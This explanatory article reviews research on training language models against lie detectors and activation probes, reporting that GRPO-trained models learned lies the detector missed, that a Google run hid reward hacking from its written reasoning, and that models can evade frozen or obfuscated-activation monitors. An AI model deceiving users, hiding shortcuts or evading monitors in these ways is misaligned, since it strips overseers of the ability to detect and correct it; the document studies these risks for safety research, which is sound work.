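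They trained both versions and an ordinary probe to recognise unsafe prompts, then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the range of average AUROC losses over four fine-tuning set-ups for each model.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

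The six-layer version lost much less than the ordinary probe on both models. The single-layer version did worse than the ordinary probe on the larger model in all four set-ups, so anchors alone do not make a probe robust.

The six-layer probes in the table used anchor activations from the old model. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors with the updated model, these probes did about as well in some set-ups and worse in others. These results do not support the explanation that anchors help because an update moves them and new prompts together, preserving the angles between them. Joining several layers may account for much of the improvement. The comparison covers only AUROC, so an operator would still need to check the false-positive rate after an update.

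Because the number of angles depends only on the number of anchors, the same probe can even read a different model with longer activations or more layers. An operator could then replace a model without collecting new labels, but the transfer does not always work. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on three or four models to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct. When transferred to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, these probes had an AUROC of 0.52, little better than guessing, while probes trained directly on that model reached 0.79.

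## Training in which a lie detector grades the model's answers

When a monitor helps decide which answers a model learns from, it can read the activations of a fixed copy of the model from before training. Developers run each answer through that copy and score the result. Changes to the trained model's weights do not affect the copy, so the model can lower the score only by changing what it writes.

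### From a probe to a reward

Cundy and Gleave simulated a company that uses two kinds of labeller to judge answers. Cheap labellers prefer a plausible lie to the truth because they do not notice the lie. Expensive labellers do notice, but the company can afford few of them. It therefore has them label a small set of answers, trains a lie detector on that set, and then sends them only the answers that the detector flags. In the experiment, a fixed rule stood in for both kinds of labeller.

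Cundy and Gleave's dataset pairs each of its 65,000 questions with an honest answer and a lie, both written in advance by language models. In one example, a finance director asks an app whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the app's notes show that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The honest answer reports this and the lie denies it. The researchers used 5% of the questions to train the detector and set its threshold, 90% to train the model and 5% to test it.

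The detector was a logistic probe that read the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the answer. Its AUROC was 0.993. It caught about 68% of lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 91% at 1%, and more than 99% only at rates above 10%. Cundy and Gleave varied the threshold to find out how this trade-off between missed lies and false alarms affects training.

An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, an honest answer 1 and a detected lie −1. An honest answer kept its reward even if the detector flagged it, because the expensive labeller would see that it was true. The researchers then used these rewards to mark one answer in each pair as preferred, at random, with the probability

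P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

An undetected lie wins 73% of the time and a detected lie wins 12%. Cundy and Gleave report 5% for detected lies, but their rewards yield 12%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, also gives 12%. Training does not use the detector after this labelling.

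### Two ways to learn from the labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a reference model as the baseline. The model writes no answers during training, so it learns only from lies already in the dataset.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) lets the model try out new answers. It requires a reward model, a second network trained on the labelled pairs to predict how good an answer is. The model in training writes eight answers to each question, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

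Suppose that five of the eight answers are honest, two are lies that the detector would catch and one is a lie that it would miss. If the reward model predicts the rewards perfectly, the average is

(5 × 1 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2) / 8 = 0.625

Each honest answer scores 0.375 above the average, and the undetected lie scores 1.375 above it, so training reinforces that lie more than three times as strongly as any single honest answer. As such lies become more common, the average rises above 1, and honest answers then score below average.

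### How often the trained models lied

With GRPO, more than 85% of answers were lies when the detector's true-positive rate was below about 70% to 75%, though this threshold is closer to 60% in an appendix to the paper. When the rate was above 90%, the models were mostly honest. With DPO, the share of lies rose gradually as the detector got weaker, but stayed below 25% at realistic true-positive rates. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

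| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Llama lied in about 22% of its answers before this training. Many of these lies were trivial or came in scenarios where outsiders were forcing the assistant to lie. Compared with this baseline, DPO left the model about as honest or slightly more honest, while GRPO with the weaker detector made it lie nearly always.

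The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. When the detector's true-positive rate was around 70%, a strong penalty brought the share of lies close to zero, but with a penalty weight (β) below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At β = 0.001, the answers also became nearly identical in form, with a few details filled in for each question. The penalty made much less difference when the true-positive rate was around 90%.

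These results explain why a penalty on outputs can help in this setting. The model can evade the detector only by writing differently, and the penalty discourages that. But this works only if the reference model is honest, since the penalty would keep the trained model just as close to a dishonest one. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models now use much weaker KL penalties, so a penalty as strong as the one that kept their small model honest may be impractical elsewhere.

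### Why lying paid

If the detector caught every lie with the same probability t, whatever its wording, the average reward for lying would be

2 × (1 − t) + (−1) × t = 2 − 3t

Honesty earns 1, so lying would earn more on average only if 2 − 3t were greater than 1, which requires a true-positive rate (t) below one third. When detected and undetected lies are counted together, the lie is preferred in more than half of the labelled pairs only if the true-positive rate is below about 38%. A reward model that could not distinguish one lie from another should therefore favour honesty above that rate.

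| True-positive rate | Average reward for a lie | Pairs in which the lie is preferred | Undetected lies in the 58,500 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 | 55% | 40,950 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 43% | 29,250 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 30% | 17,550 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 18% | 5,850 |

When the detector caught 70% of the dataset's lies, an average lie from the dataset earned far less than an honest answer, but GRPO still produced models that mostly lied. Their lies must have been better than average at getting past the detector. If a share e of a model's lies goes undetected, lying earns 3e − 1 on average, which is more than the 1 earned by an honest answer when e is above two thirds. For lying to earn more, training had to raise the undetected share from 30% to above two thirds, and the trained models' lies did get past the detector used in their training nearly every time.

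When the detector caught 90% of lies, the reward model was probably more of an obstacle to GRPO finding such lies than their rarity. The reward model has to recognise an undetected lie before training can reinforce it, and it gets only a third as many examples at 90% as at 70%. Undetected lies would still have come up often enough in sampling. If each lie had an independent 10% chance of passing, a group of eight would include at least one that passed 57% of the time, compared with 94% for a detector that catches 70%.

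Cundy and Gleave tested part of this explanation with a second reward model, which learned from the actual rewards instead of the noisier preferences. It recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector's true-positive rate was 70%, but only about 35% when the rate was 88%. With this reward model, GRPO began to produce mostly dishonest models at a true-positive rate of around 75% instead of 60%, by the appendix's count. Both results would be expected if the model learns from the reward model which lies go undetected.

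The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the share of lies changed much more than recognition did between the same two points, rising from about 25% to about 90%. However, the two need not change in proportion, because training keeps pushing the model towards whichever kind of answer scores higher. A small change in the scores can therefore determine whether the model becomes mostly honest or mostly dishonest.

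In the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how often each reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer. The more often this happened, the more undetected lies the final model told, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama models and 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen models. In most of their set-ups, how often the reference model lied predicted undetected lies about as well. These are correlations across training runs, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

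DPO used the same pairs as GRPO but had no way to try out new lies. With an 82% detector, the labels preferred a lie in 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to DPO's lack of exploration. However, GRPO also has a separate reward model, and the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributes.

### Lies just below the threshold

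Nearly all of the dishonest GRPO model's lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers, so they were less well hidden than the detection rate suggests. Training rewarded the model for getting lies under the threshold and gave it little reason to lower their scores further. Models trained with weaker detectors also told more lies that a fixed detector with a true-positive rate of around 80% could catch.

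On one question from the test set, the lie detector scored a direct lie at 0.99999 and the honest answer at about 0.00000002. Three evasive answers from a GRPO-trained model, which were vague or partly true, scored 0.000002, 0.0006 and 0.12. All three would fall below most thresholds for flagging a lie, although the lowest was still about a hundred times the honest answer's score.

An operator could therefore catch many of these lies by lowering the threshold, but this would also produce more false alarms. How many more depends on how often the model is honest. Flagging almost every answer from a model that lies 93% of the time would produce few false alarms. But the DPO model was honest 85% of the time, and its answers also scored higher than the dataset's honest ones, so a lower threshold would flag many honest answers.

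Lowering the detector's threshold does not always help. In one example from Hollinsworth and colleagues, a political activist asks an assistant how preparations for a protest are going. The assistant knows that the activist's personal data has leaked to the company the protest targets. One trained model's answer omitted the leak and scored 0.0009, while another's disclosed it and scored 0.0043. Any threshold low enough to flag the first answer would also flag the second.

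Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained new probes on the activations of the trained models, but the share of undetected lies changed by no more than the normal variation between runs. After ordinary updates, by contrast, refitted probes usually recovered most of the lost accuracy. The difference makes sense if these lies escape detection because of how they are written. A new probe trained on ordinary lies can correct for changes in the model's activations, but its training data still lacks the unusual lies.

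### Larger models and unfamiliar answers

Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of model size among models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the GRPO experiments to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters, using a closely related training method. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that each model ended about equally far from its reference model, because a fixed penalty weight holds some models closer than others.

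With a detector true-positive rate of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The share also fell with model size at lower true-positive rates, but the trend was less certain below 80%. The effect of size was hard to predict because larger models make better detectors but also better reward models, which are more able to learn which lies the detector misses. At true-positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models did favour undetected lies more strongly. The researchers attribute the overall improvement to larger reference models lying less to begin with.

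The rates in the two papers are not directly comparable, because the follow-up counted misleading omissions as lies, whereas Cundy and Gleave counted only answers that contradicted the facts. Some of the undetected lies also predate the reinforcement learning. The larger models with good detectors told fewer undetected lies after it than before, so the remaining 14% does not measure learned evasion.

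The detector's main weakness was false alarms on unfamiliar text. In the basic set-up, the detector and the model trained on answers from the same source. When the researchers kept that detector but trained each model on its own answers, the detector flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's honest answers at high true-positive rates. In another test, a detector trained on MASK, a dataset of questions that pressure models to lie, flagged over 30% of honest answers from Qwen models at a true-positive rate of 90%.

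False alarms matter because the point of the detector is to save expensive labels. Cundy and Gleave work through a case with 120,000 answers, of which one in ten is a lie. Finding enough lies to train a detector takes 3,000 expensive labels. If it catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers, the number of further labels is

120,000 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 15,000

If the company spread the same 18,000 labels at random, it would check only 15% of the lies. The average reward for lying would be 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, so training would reward lying. With the detector, the average reward for lying is −0.4, as long as the model does not learn which lies the detector misses. A detector that caught 90% of lies but flagged 30% of honest answers would send 43,200 answers to the expensive labellers, more than a third of the total.

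A cheaper version of the method rejects every flagged answer without having anyone check it, so honest answers flagged by mistake also receive −1. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, with good detectors, this version worked about as well as the original, with an undetected-lie rate of roughly 10% to 20% in a 70-billion-parameter model. In Cundy and Gleave's earlier and much smaller test, one model trained this way with a 95% detector lied far more than expected. They suggest penalties for harmless answers may have helped the reward model learn what the detector responds to.

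### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Cundy and Gleave gave the model a reason to lie by rewarding undetected lies more than true answers. Developers who use a probe as a reward would usually not add such a bonus. *Features as Rewards* (2026), by Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, describes using probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google.

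Their system has four steps:

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe marks the words that make up each factual claim, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If that probability is high enough, the system asks Gemma in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and to write the retraction or correction.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Both read the activations of the original Gemma as it processes the text.
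4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The model in training can therefore affect its reward only through its writing, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. The full reward was a product of three scores:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scored legibility and relevance from the text. Because the reward multiplies the scores together, gibberish that scored well on the probe would still receive almost no reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, had labeled the probes' training data, using web search to check facts.

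The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of that improvement came from how the system works in use. It writes 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim, chooses the one the probes score highest and places it in the answer before Gemma continues. Prasad and colleagues divide the 58 percentage points as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
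|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections already in the answer make the rest more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the claims they address | 13 |

The original model achieved a reduction of around 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted. About half of the total effect therefore required no training. Training produced the 10 points in the first row and improved the corrections.

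There is fairly good evidence that the model learned to be more accurate, and not just to score well on the probes. Gemini, not the probes, judged the final claims and corrections, and the share of successful corrections rose during training. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it was not simply saying less. Gemini rated its answers better than the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so their general quality had hardly changed. The reward probes also chose equally good corrections when run on the trained model's activations instead of the original's.

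However, Gemini had also labelled the examples used to train the probes. If it consistently mislabelled some kind of false claim as true, the probes would have learned the same error and the final test would have missed it. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. The system caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the remaining 42% badly.

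The different incentives may explain much of the contrast with Cundy and Gleave's results. A false correction that evaded Goodfire's probe earned no more reward than a true one with the same score. When Gemma could not give the right answer, it could still earn a reward honestly by retracting the claim. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but accept that more training could change this. They trained for only 360 steps and did not test weaker probes, so their results do not show how accurate a probe must be to keep evasion harder than the intended behaviour.

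Developers have a strong financial reason to find out whether models trained this way learn to evade the detector. The researchers spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and they estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost around $344,000.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Grading can hide a signal even when no one reads the model's activations. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers can search this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any production model.

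According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

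A second, similar run supports the view that the penalty caused the model's silence about its shortcuts. In that run, the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is only one comparison between two small runs, and the 26% increase may have had other causes. Google now cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

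The model in Google's run could evade detection more easily than the one in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. A lie detector grades the answer itself, so to evade it a model has to find a different lie that still deceives the user. In Google's run, the reasoning was separate from the solution, so the model could stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it. Google's figures cover only the written text, so they don't show whether a probe on the model's activations would still have detected the shortcuts it didn't mention.

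## Training on readings of the model's own activations

When a probe reads a fixed copy of the model, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the model in training can lower the probe's score only by writing something different. If developers instead run the probe on the model they are training, each update changes the activations the probe reads, so the model can also lower the score by writing the same text with different activations.

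Developers can build the probe's reading into training in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they can make the probe's score part of the reward. They can also add the score to the loss, the number that training reduces at each step, so that every step changes the model's weights directly to lower the score.

The score of a linear probe, w·h + b, falls fastest when the activation h moves in the direction opposite to the weights w. In the earlier example, a probe with weights (1, 0.5, −2), a constant of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 gave the activation (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.8 and raised an alarm. Subtracting a tenth of the weights from that activation gives (1.9, −1.05, 0.7), which scores 0.275 and passes, although no entry has changed by more than 0.2. Training can produce a shift like this on every text, though only indirectly, by changing the earlier layers.

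### What a linear probe can read

A shift against w defeats one particular probe, but another linear probe might still read the property. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved that some linear probe can beat a constant guess if the bad cases and the harmless cases differ at all in their average activation, and that none can if the averages are the same.

A constant guess gives every case the same score, and "beat" here means having a lower average loss. The theorem covers every convex loss, a class that includes the one used in logistic regression. For such a loss, the average over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. If both groups have the average activation m, a linear probe gives both the average score w·m + b, so

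average loss of the probe ≥ loss from giving every case the score w·m + b

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, and no choice of w gets below the best of those.

The theorem does not rule out every useful linear alarm. Suppose that all harmless replies have the value 0 along some direction, while two thirds of the harmful ones have −1 and the rest have 2. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gives this direction no weight. But an alarm set to go off at 2 would catch a third of the harmful replies with no false alarms, and a non-linear probe that flagged any value far from 0 would catch them all. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can sometimes have an AUROC above 0.5 even when the two groups have equal averages. The best-fitting logistic probe, however, gives every case the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on the data used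 to fit it.

A model can therefore evade a frozen probe much more easily than it can evade every linear probe. Shifting every activation by the same amount can defeat a frozen probe, but it leaves the gap between the two groups' averages unchanged, so a refitted probe works as well as the old one did before the shift. To defeat every linear probe, training has to make the two averages equal. Making them nearly equal may be enough in practice, because the theorem guarantees only that some probe does better than guessing when the averages differ, and linear probes detect the property poorly when the gap is small compared with the spread within each group.

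### Three outcomes and the checks that separate them

After training on a probe's readings, the behaviour may have stopped. It may also continue, with a signal that has moved to where the old probe misses it or that probes of that kind can no longer read. The table shows what developers would find in each case.

| Outcome | Independent test of behaviour | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
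| The behaviour stops | Little bad behaviour | Few alarms | Usually still recognises bad behaviour in text from elsewhere |
| The signal moves | Bad behaviour continues | Few alarms | Works |
| The signal becomes unreadable | Bad behaviour continues | Few alarms | Fails |

The frozen probe gives the same result in every row, so developers need both of the other checks. If a refitted linear probe fails, they can try a non-linear one before concluding that the information is gone.

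A model might both stop misbehaving and lose the readable signal, which would leave developers without a warning if the behaviour came back. Once the behaviour has stopped, the results of refitting the monitor are hard to interpret, because the model no longer produces bad examples of its own and researchers have to use text from another source. This tests whether the model recognises harmful text, not whether the signal would appear if the model produced such text itself.

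### Frozen and updated probes

Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen carried out both checks in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, published in September 2026. They wanted to know whether they could train a model to stop helping with harmful requests using only a probe. They used Mistral 7B, which its developer had not trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse they had removed.

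They fitted the first probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from a public dataset. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the probe scored every token of its replies at one layer. With z as the score of a token, positive if the probe classed it as harmful, the loss for that token was

max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 0.8 adds 1.8 to the loss, one at −0.4 adds 0.6, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. A KL penalty on ordinary requests kept the model's other behaviour close to the original.

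With a frozen probe, this loss fell to zero while the models kept complying. Another language model rated the harmfulness of replies to 100 test requests, and the average stayed above 0.40 with every model and type of probe. Training had moved the activations of both harmful and harmless replies across the probe's boundary. The loss allows this because it is zero whenever every token scores below −1, whether or not the two groups differ. A refitted linear probe could still separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, about the same as before training.

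In other runs, the researchers retrained the probe on the same 1,500 labelled replies after every update to the model. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the models kept at least 95% of their average score on three tests of general ability. Results were similar whether each new probe started from scratch or from the old weights. By the end, the linear probe's direction had turned by up to about 90 degrees, leaving it almost unrelated to the original direction.

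A likely explanation is that updating the probe removes the easiest form of evasion. The labelled replies pass through the same changed model, so a uniform shift in activations moves them too, and the new boundary moves with them. The model can still lower its score by writing text it represents as harmless, or by making harmful and harmless text look alike internally. Within 50 steps, training mostly changed what the models wrote.

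The table shows how well refitted linear probes could read the two properties afterwards. In some runs, the researchers trained the model on 16 non-linear probes, any of which could flag a token.

| | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training on one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training on 16 non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

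The losses were small, and training on non-linear probes did not make the signal detectable only by non-linear probes. Most changes on other sets of text were similarly small. The largest was on Mistral, where AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on replies to the requests used in training.

These figures only partly show how well an operator could still monitor the models. The table uses replies from existing datasets, so it does not directly test whether a probe would catch the harmful replies that the trained models still wrote. AUROC also does not show how many bad cases an alarm would catch at a low false-positive rate. Each figure comes from the best layer, but some later layers became harder to read when the researchers refitted the probe from scratch after each update.

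A surviving signal can be difficult to interpret. In one reply, the trained Llama turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe that still contained the word "bomb". A new probe scored the reply as harmless on average but gave that word its highest scores. The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe may be responding to a word that often appears in harmful text.

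### Training for honesty

The experiment on dishonesty used Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The probes read 16 layers, and training lasted 30 steps. The researchers measured honesty on 100 questions from MASK, the dataset of questions that pressure models to lie. The score rose from 0.47 before training to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with sets of non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear probes.

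The improvement is encouraging, especially because the probes were fitted on a different dataset and did not work well on MASK. Before any training, a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 there. However, the researchers chose which version of each model to analyse by its score on these same 100 questions, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new questions. With so few questions, the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 could also be due to chance.

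### Recipes, placeholders and empty answers

In the versions the researchers selected, models trained on harmfulness probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of replies. Some replies redirected the request towards a harmless subject, as the recipe did. Others seemed to comply but contained only placeholders, and some were empty. A large share of replies were disrupted text, such as endless repetition, particularly on Mistral.

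A harmfulness rating counts all of these as improvements, because none of them helps anyone do harm. The loss has the same limitation, since it penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer is. Neither model already tended to refuse, so training had no such habit to strengthen. The tests of general ability missed the problem because they consist of ordinary questions and instructions.

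The model trained for honesty still gave coherent answers. When a user demanded an article proving that the T. rex never existed, it offered to help with the argument but insisted that the dinosaur was real. The model could probably already give an honest answer, whereas a model that doesn't refuse has no obvious harmless way to answer a request for a bomb tutorial. The model in Prasad and colleagues' system at Goodfire had a similar advantage, because it could always earn a reward by retracting a claim.

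Because the trained models almost never refuse, they are less vulnerable to an attack that disables a model's safeguards by removing the direction in its activations that leads to refusals. This attack raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07. Training on probes also needed less data than DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On Mistral, it gave a better balance of safety and ability until DPO had 5,000 pairs.

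### Why the training method matters

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways of using a frozen probe. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, to respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset. Before training, a separate text classifier judged about 22% to 23% of the model's replies toxic.

In the DPO version, the original model wrote five replies to each comment. The probe scored them, and training taught the model to prefer the reply with the lowest score to the one with the highest. In the other version, the model learned to reproduce toxic comments, as it might when a developer trains on unfiltered text from social media. The probe's reading entered the loss:

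loss = ordinary training loss + λ × p

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic, calculated from the activations of the model being trained, and λ is the penalty's weight.

Wehner and Fritz kept some probes out of training and fitted others afterwards. The table gives the AUROC of each group.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
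|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO reduced toxicity and left the probes accurate. The penalty did little. Each toxicity rate comes from 100 comments, so a difference of three replies is well within chance. In a preliminary test with ten probes, increasing λ from 1 to 1,000 had no consistent effect either. The probe used in training lost some accuracy, but refitted probes were as accurate as before. Wehner and Fritz think the scores mostly moved down together and that a lower threshold would therefore restore much of the lost accuracy.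 Training on a frozen probe moved the scores of Llama and Mistral in the same way.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the signal the probes read because the model needs it to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. A simpler explanation is that the probe scored the replies only once, using the original model, so DPO never used the trained model's activations and rewarded only changes in what the model wrote.

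With the penalty, the toxic comments were fixed, so training could lower the probe's reading only by changing the activations that went with those words, not by choosing different words. Meanwhile, the rest of the loss rewarded the model for learning to write the comments. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, the models wrote their own replies, so they could lower the probe's reading honestly. They did so only when the researchers kept updating the probe, which suggests that a model needs an honest way to lower its score and that evasion must not be easier.

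Neither explanation of the DPO results accounts for the drop to 0.770 when a text classifier chose the replies, since that method did not act on activations either. The drop may be partly noise, because Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and few toxic replies remained for testing the probes. They also chose toxicity because it is easy to detect in text, so their results may not extend to deception.

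### Results on deliberate evasion

These studies trained models on a probe's score while also training, or trying to preserve, other behaviour. Other researchers have tested monitors under direct pressure to evade them. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that harmful behaviour can continue while probes and outlier detectors miss it. Some probe designs were more robust, however, and evasion made a model worse at the complex task of writing database queries. Summarising earlier work on reinforcement learning, Shire and Kim report that monitors that judge tokens individually are highly vulnerable, while attention probes and probes that keep the highest score remain robust. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to evade monitors it did not encounter in training.

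The loss of performance suggests that models use some of the information that monitors read, so evasion would impair performance on tasks that depend on that information. An operator cannot rely on this effect when the harmful behaviour is simple. The evidence on unfamiliar monitors also weakens the case for keeping a few probes out of training as a safeguard. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes did keep working, but their model had no particular reason to evade them.

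### Should developers train on internals at all?

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", and Wehner and Fritz cite his warning to introduce the problem. The concern is that a model will learn to evade the tools developers use to audit it, without behaving any better. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares the process to natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that a tool detects, further training creates new ones, and those the tool misses survive.

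Suppose that each round of training gives a model ten bad habits, and that a probe detects nine of them, which developers then train away. After ten rounds, the model has ten bad habits instead of a hundred, but the probe detects none of them, so the developers have lost their means of finding out what is still wrong. This example assumes that the probe never changes and that the habits it misses persist. An improved probe might find some of the ten.

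The post proposes conditions that might make such training acceptable. Developers would trust the new model no more than the version from before this training, run their evaluations on that older version, and keep it as widely available as the new one. This would preserve a model unaffected by the training, but tests on the older version would reveal little about habits the model picked up later.

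Another objection is that interpretability should be reserved for final testing. A developer who trains only on a model's behaviour can still look for problems in its written reasoning, and then in its activations. After training on the activations, the developer may have no independent evidence left. If the activations then show no problems, the model could be safe, or the training could have taught it to pass the test.

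Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that training on activations deserves research, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* argues the same. One argument for such research is that all training, including training on written answers, rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Experiments can settle whether activations are a worse stand-in than text. Activations might also reveal things that are hard to judge from text, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had noticed a test.

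The exam argument also depends on treating interpretability as a single tool. Training on a linear probe might leave non-linear probes or activation oracles intact, so a developer could train on one tool and audit with another. Current lie detectors also aren't reliable enough to serve as a final exam, so there is less to lose by training on them. Critics reply that companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has shown that it does damage. If so, the damage might occur before anyone runs the experiments that would reveal it.

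Much of the practical disagreement is about whether to update the probe during training. Some supporters of research on internals consider updating riskier. Training against a frozen probe mostly teaches a model to evade that probe, and developers can fit another afterwards. Updating the probe prevents this, but it also pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe of that type. The Zurich and Tübingen results are the best direct evidence so far, and they favour updating: training against the frozen probe failed to change the behaviour, while training against the updated one changed it and left the signal readable. But they come from runs of at most 50 steps on models with up to 14 billion parameters. A longer run would give the slower form of evasion more time to develop.

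### Separating the reading from what training changes

A more conditional defence draws an analogy with the human brain. People feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain seems to turn beliefs into reward or punishment, which resembles training on a reading of internal states. The distress does not immediately teach people to hide the friend's suffering from themselves because, on this view, the reward changes what they want, while separate learning processes keep their beliefs accurate.

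A language model has no such division. The same weights support both its representations and its behaviour, and a penalty on a probe's reading can change any of those weights. The defence therefore applies only to systems whose designers can prevent the reward from changing the states that the probe reads. Even then, a harmful plan that the probe happened to miss would be rewarded and become more common. Using a fixed copy of the model achieves a similar separation, but Cundy and Gleave's models still learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

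Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes breaking a model into parts with understandable meanings, predicting which parts a training example would change, and adjusting the training so that the model learns only what its developers intend. This would act on the training update itself rather than penalise a bad thought after it occurs. Critics argue that the pressure would move to whatever parts the tools miss or describe wrongly, so the plan's safety depends on how complete the description is.

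### What developers say about their own models

Peiris (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. According to Peiris, Anthropic used directions linked to emotions, sparse autoencoder features, and tools that put activations into words to study episodes in which the model misbehaved. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the card, adds that an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and looked for features linked to reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested.

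Scanning transcripts can create some pressure toward evasion, even without adding a probe's score to the loss. If developers keep changing the training until a feature stops flagging transcripts, they select for models that the feature does not flag. This gives the model far less feedback than a score at every step, so evasion should develop much more slowly.

In a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, and warned that a similar decline in monitorability in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It was therefore investigating activation monitors and other alternatives to reading a model's written reasoning, as well as training that would encourage models to stay monitorable without rewarding concealment.

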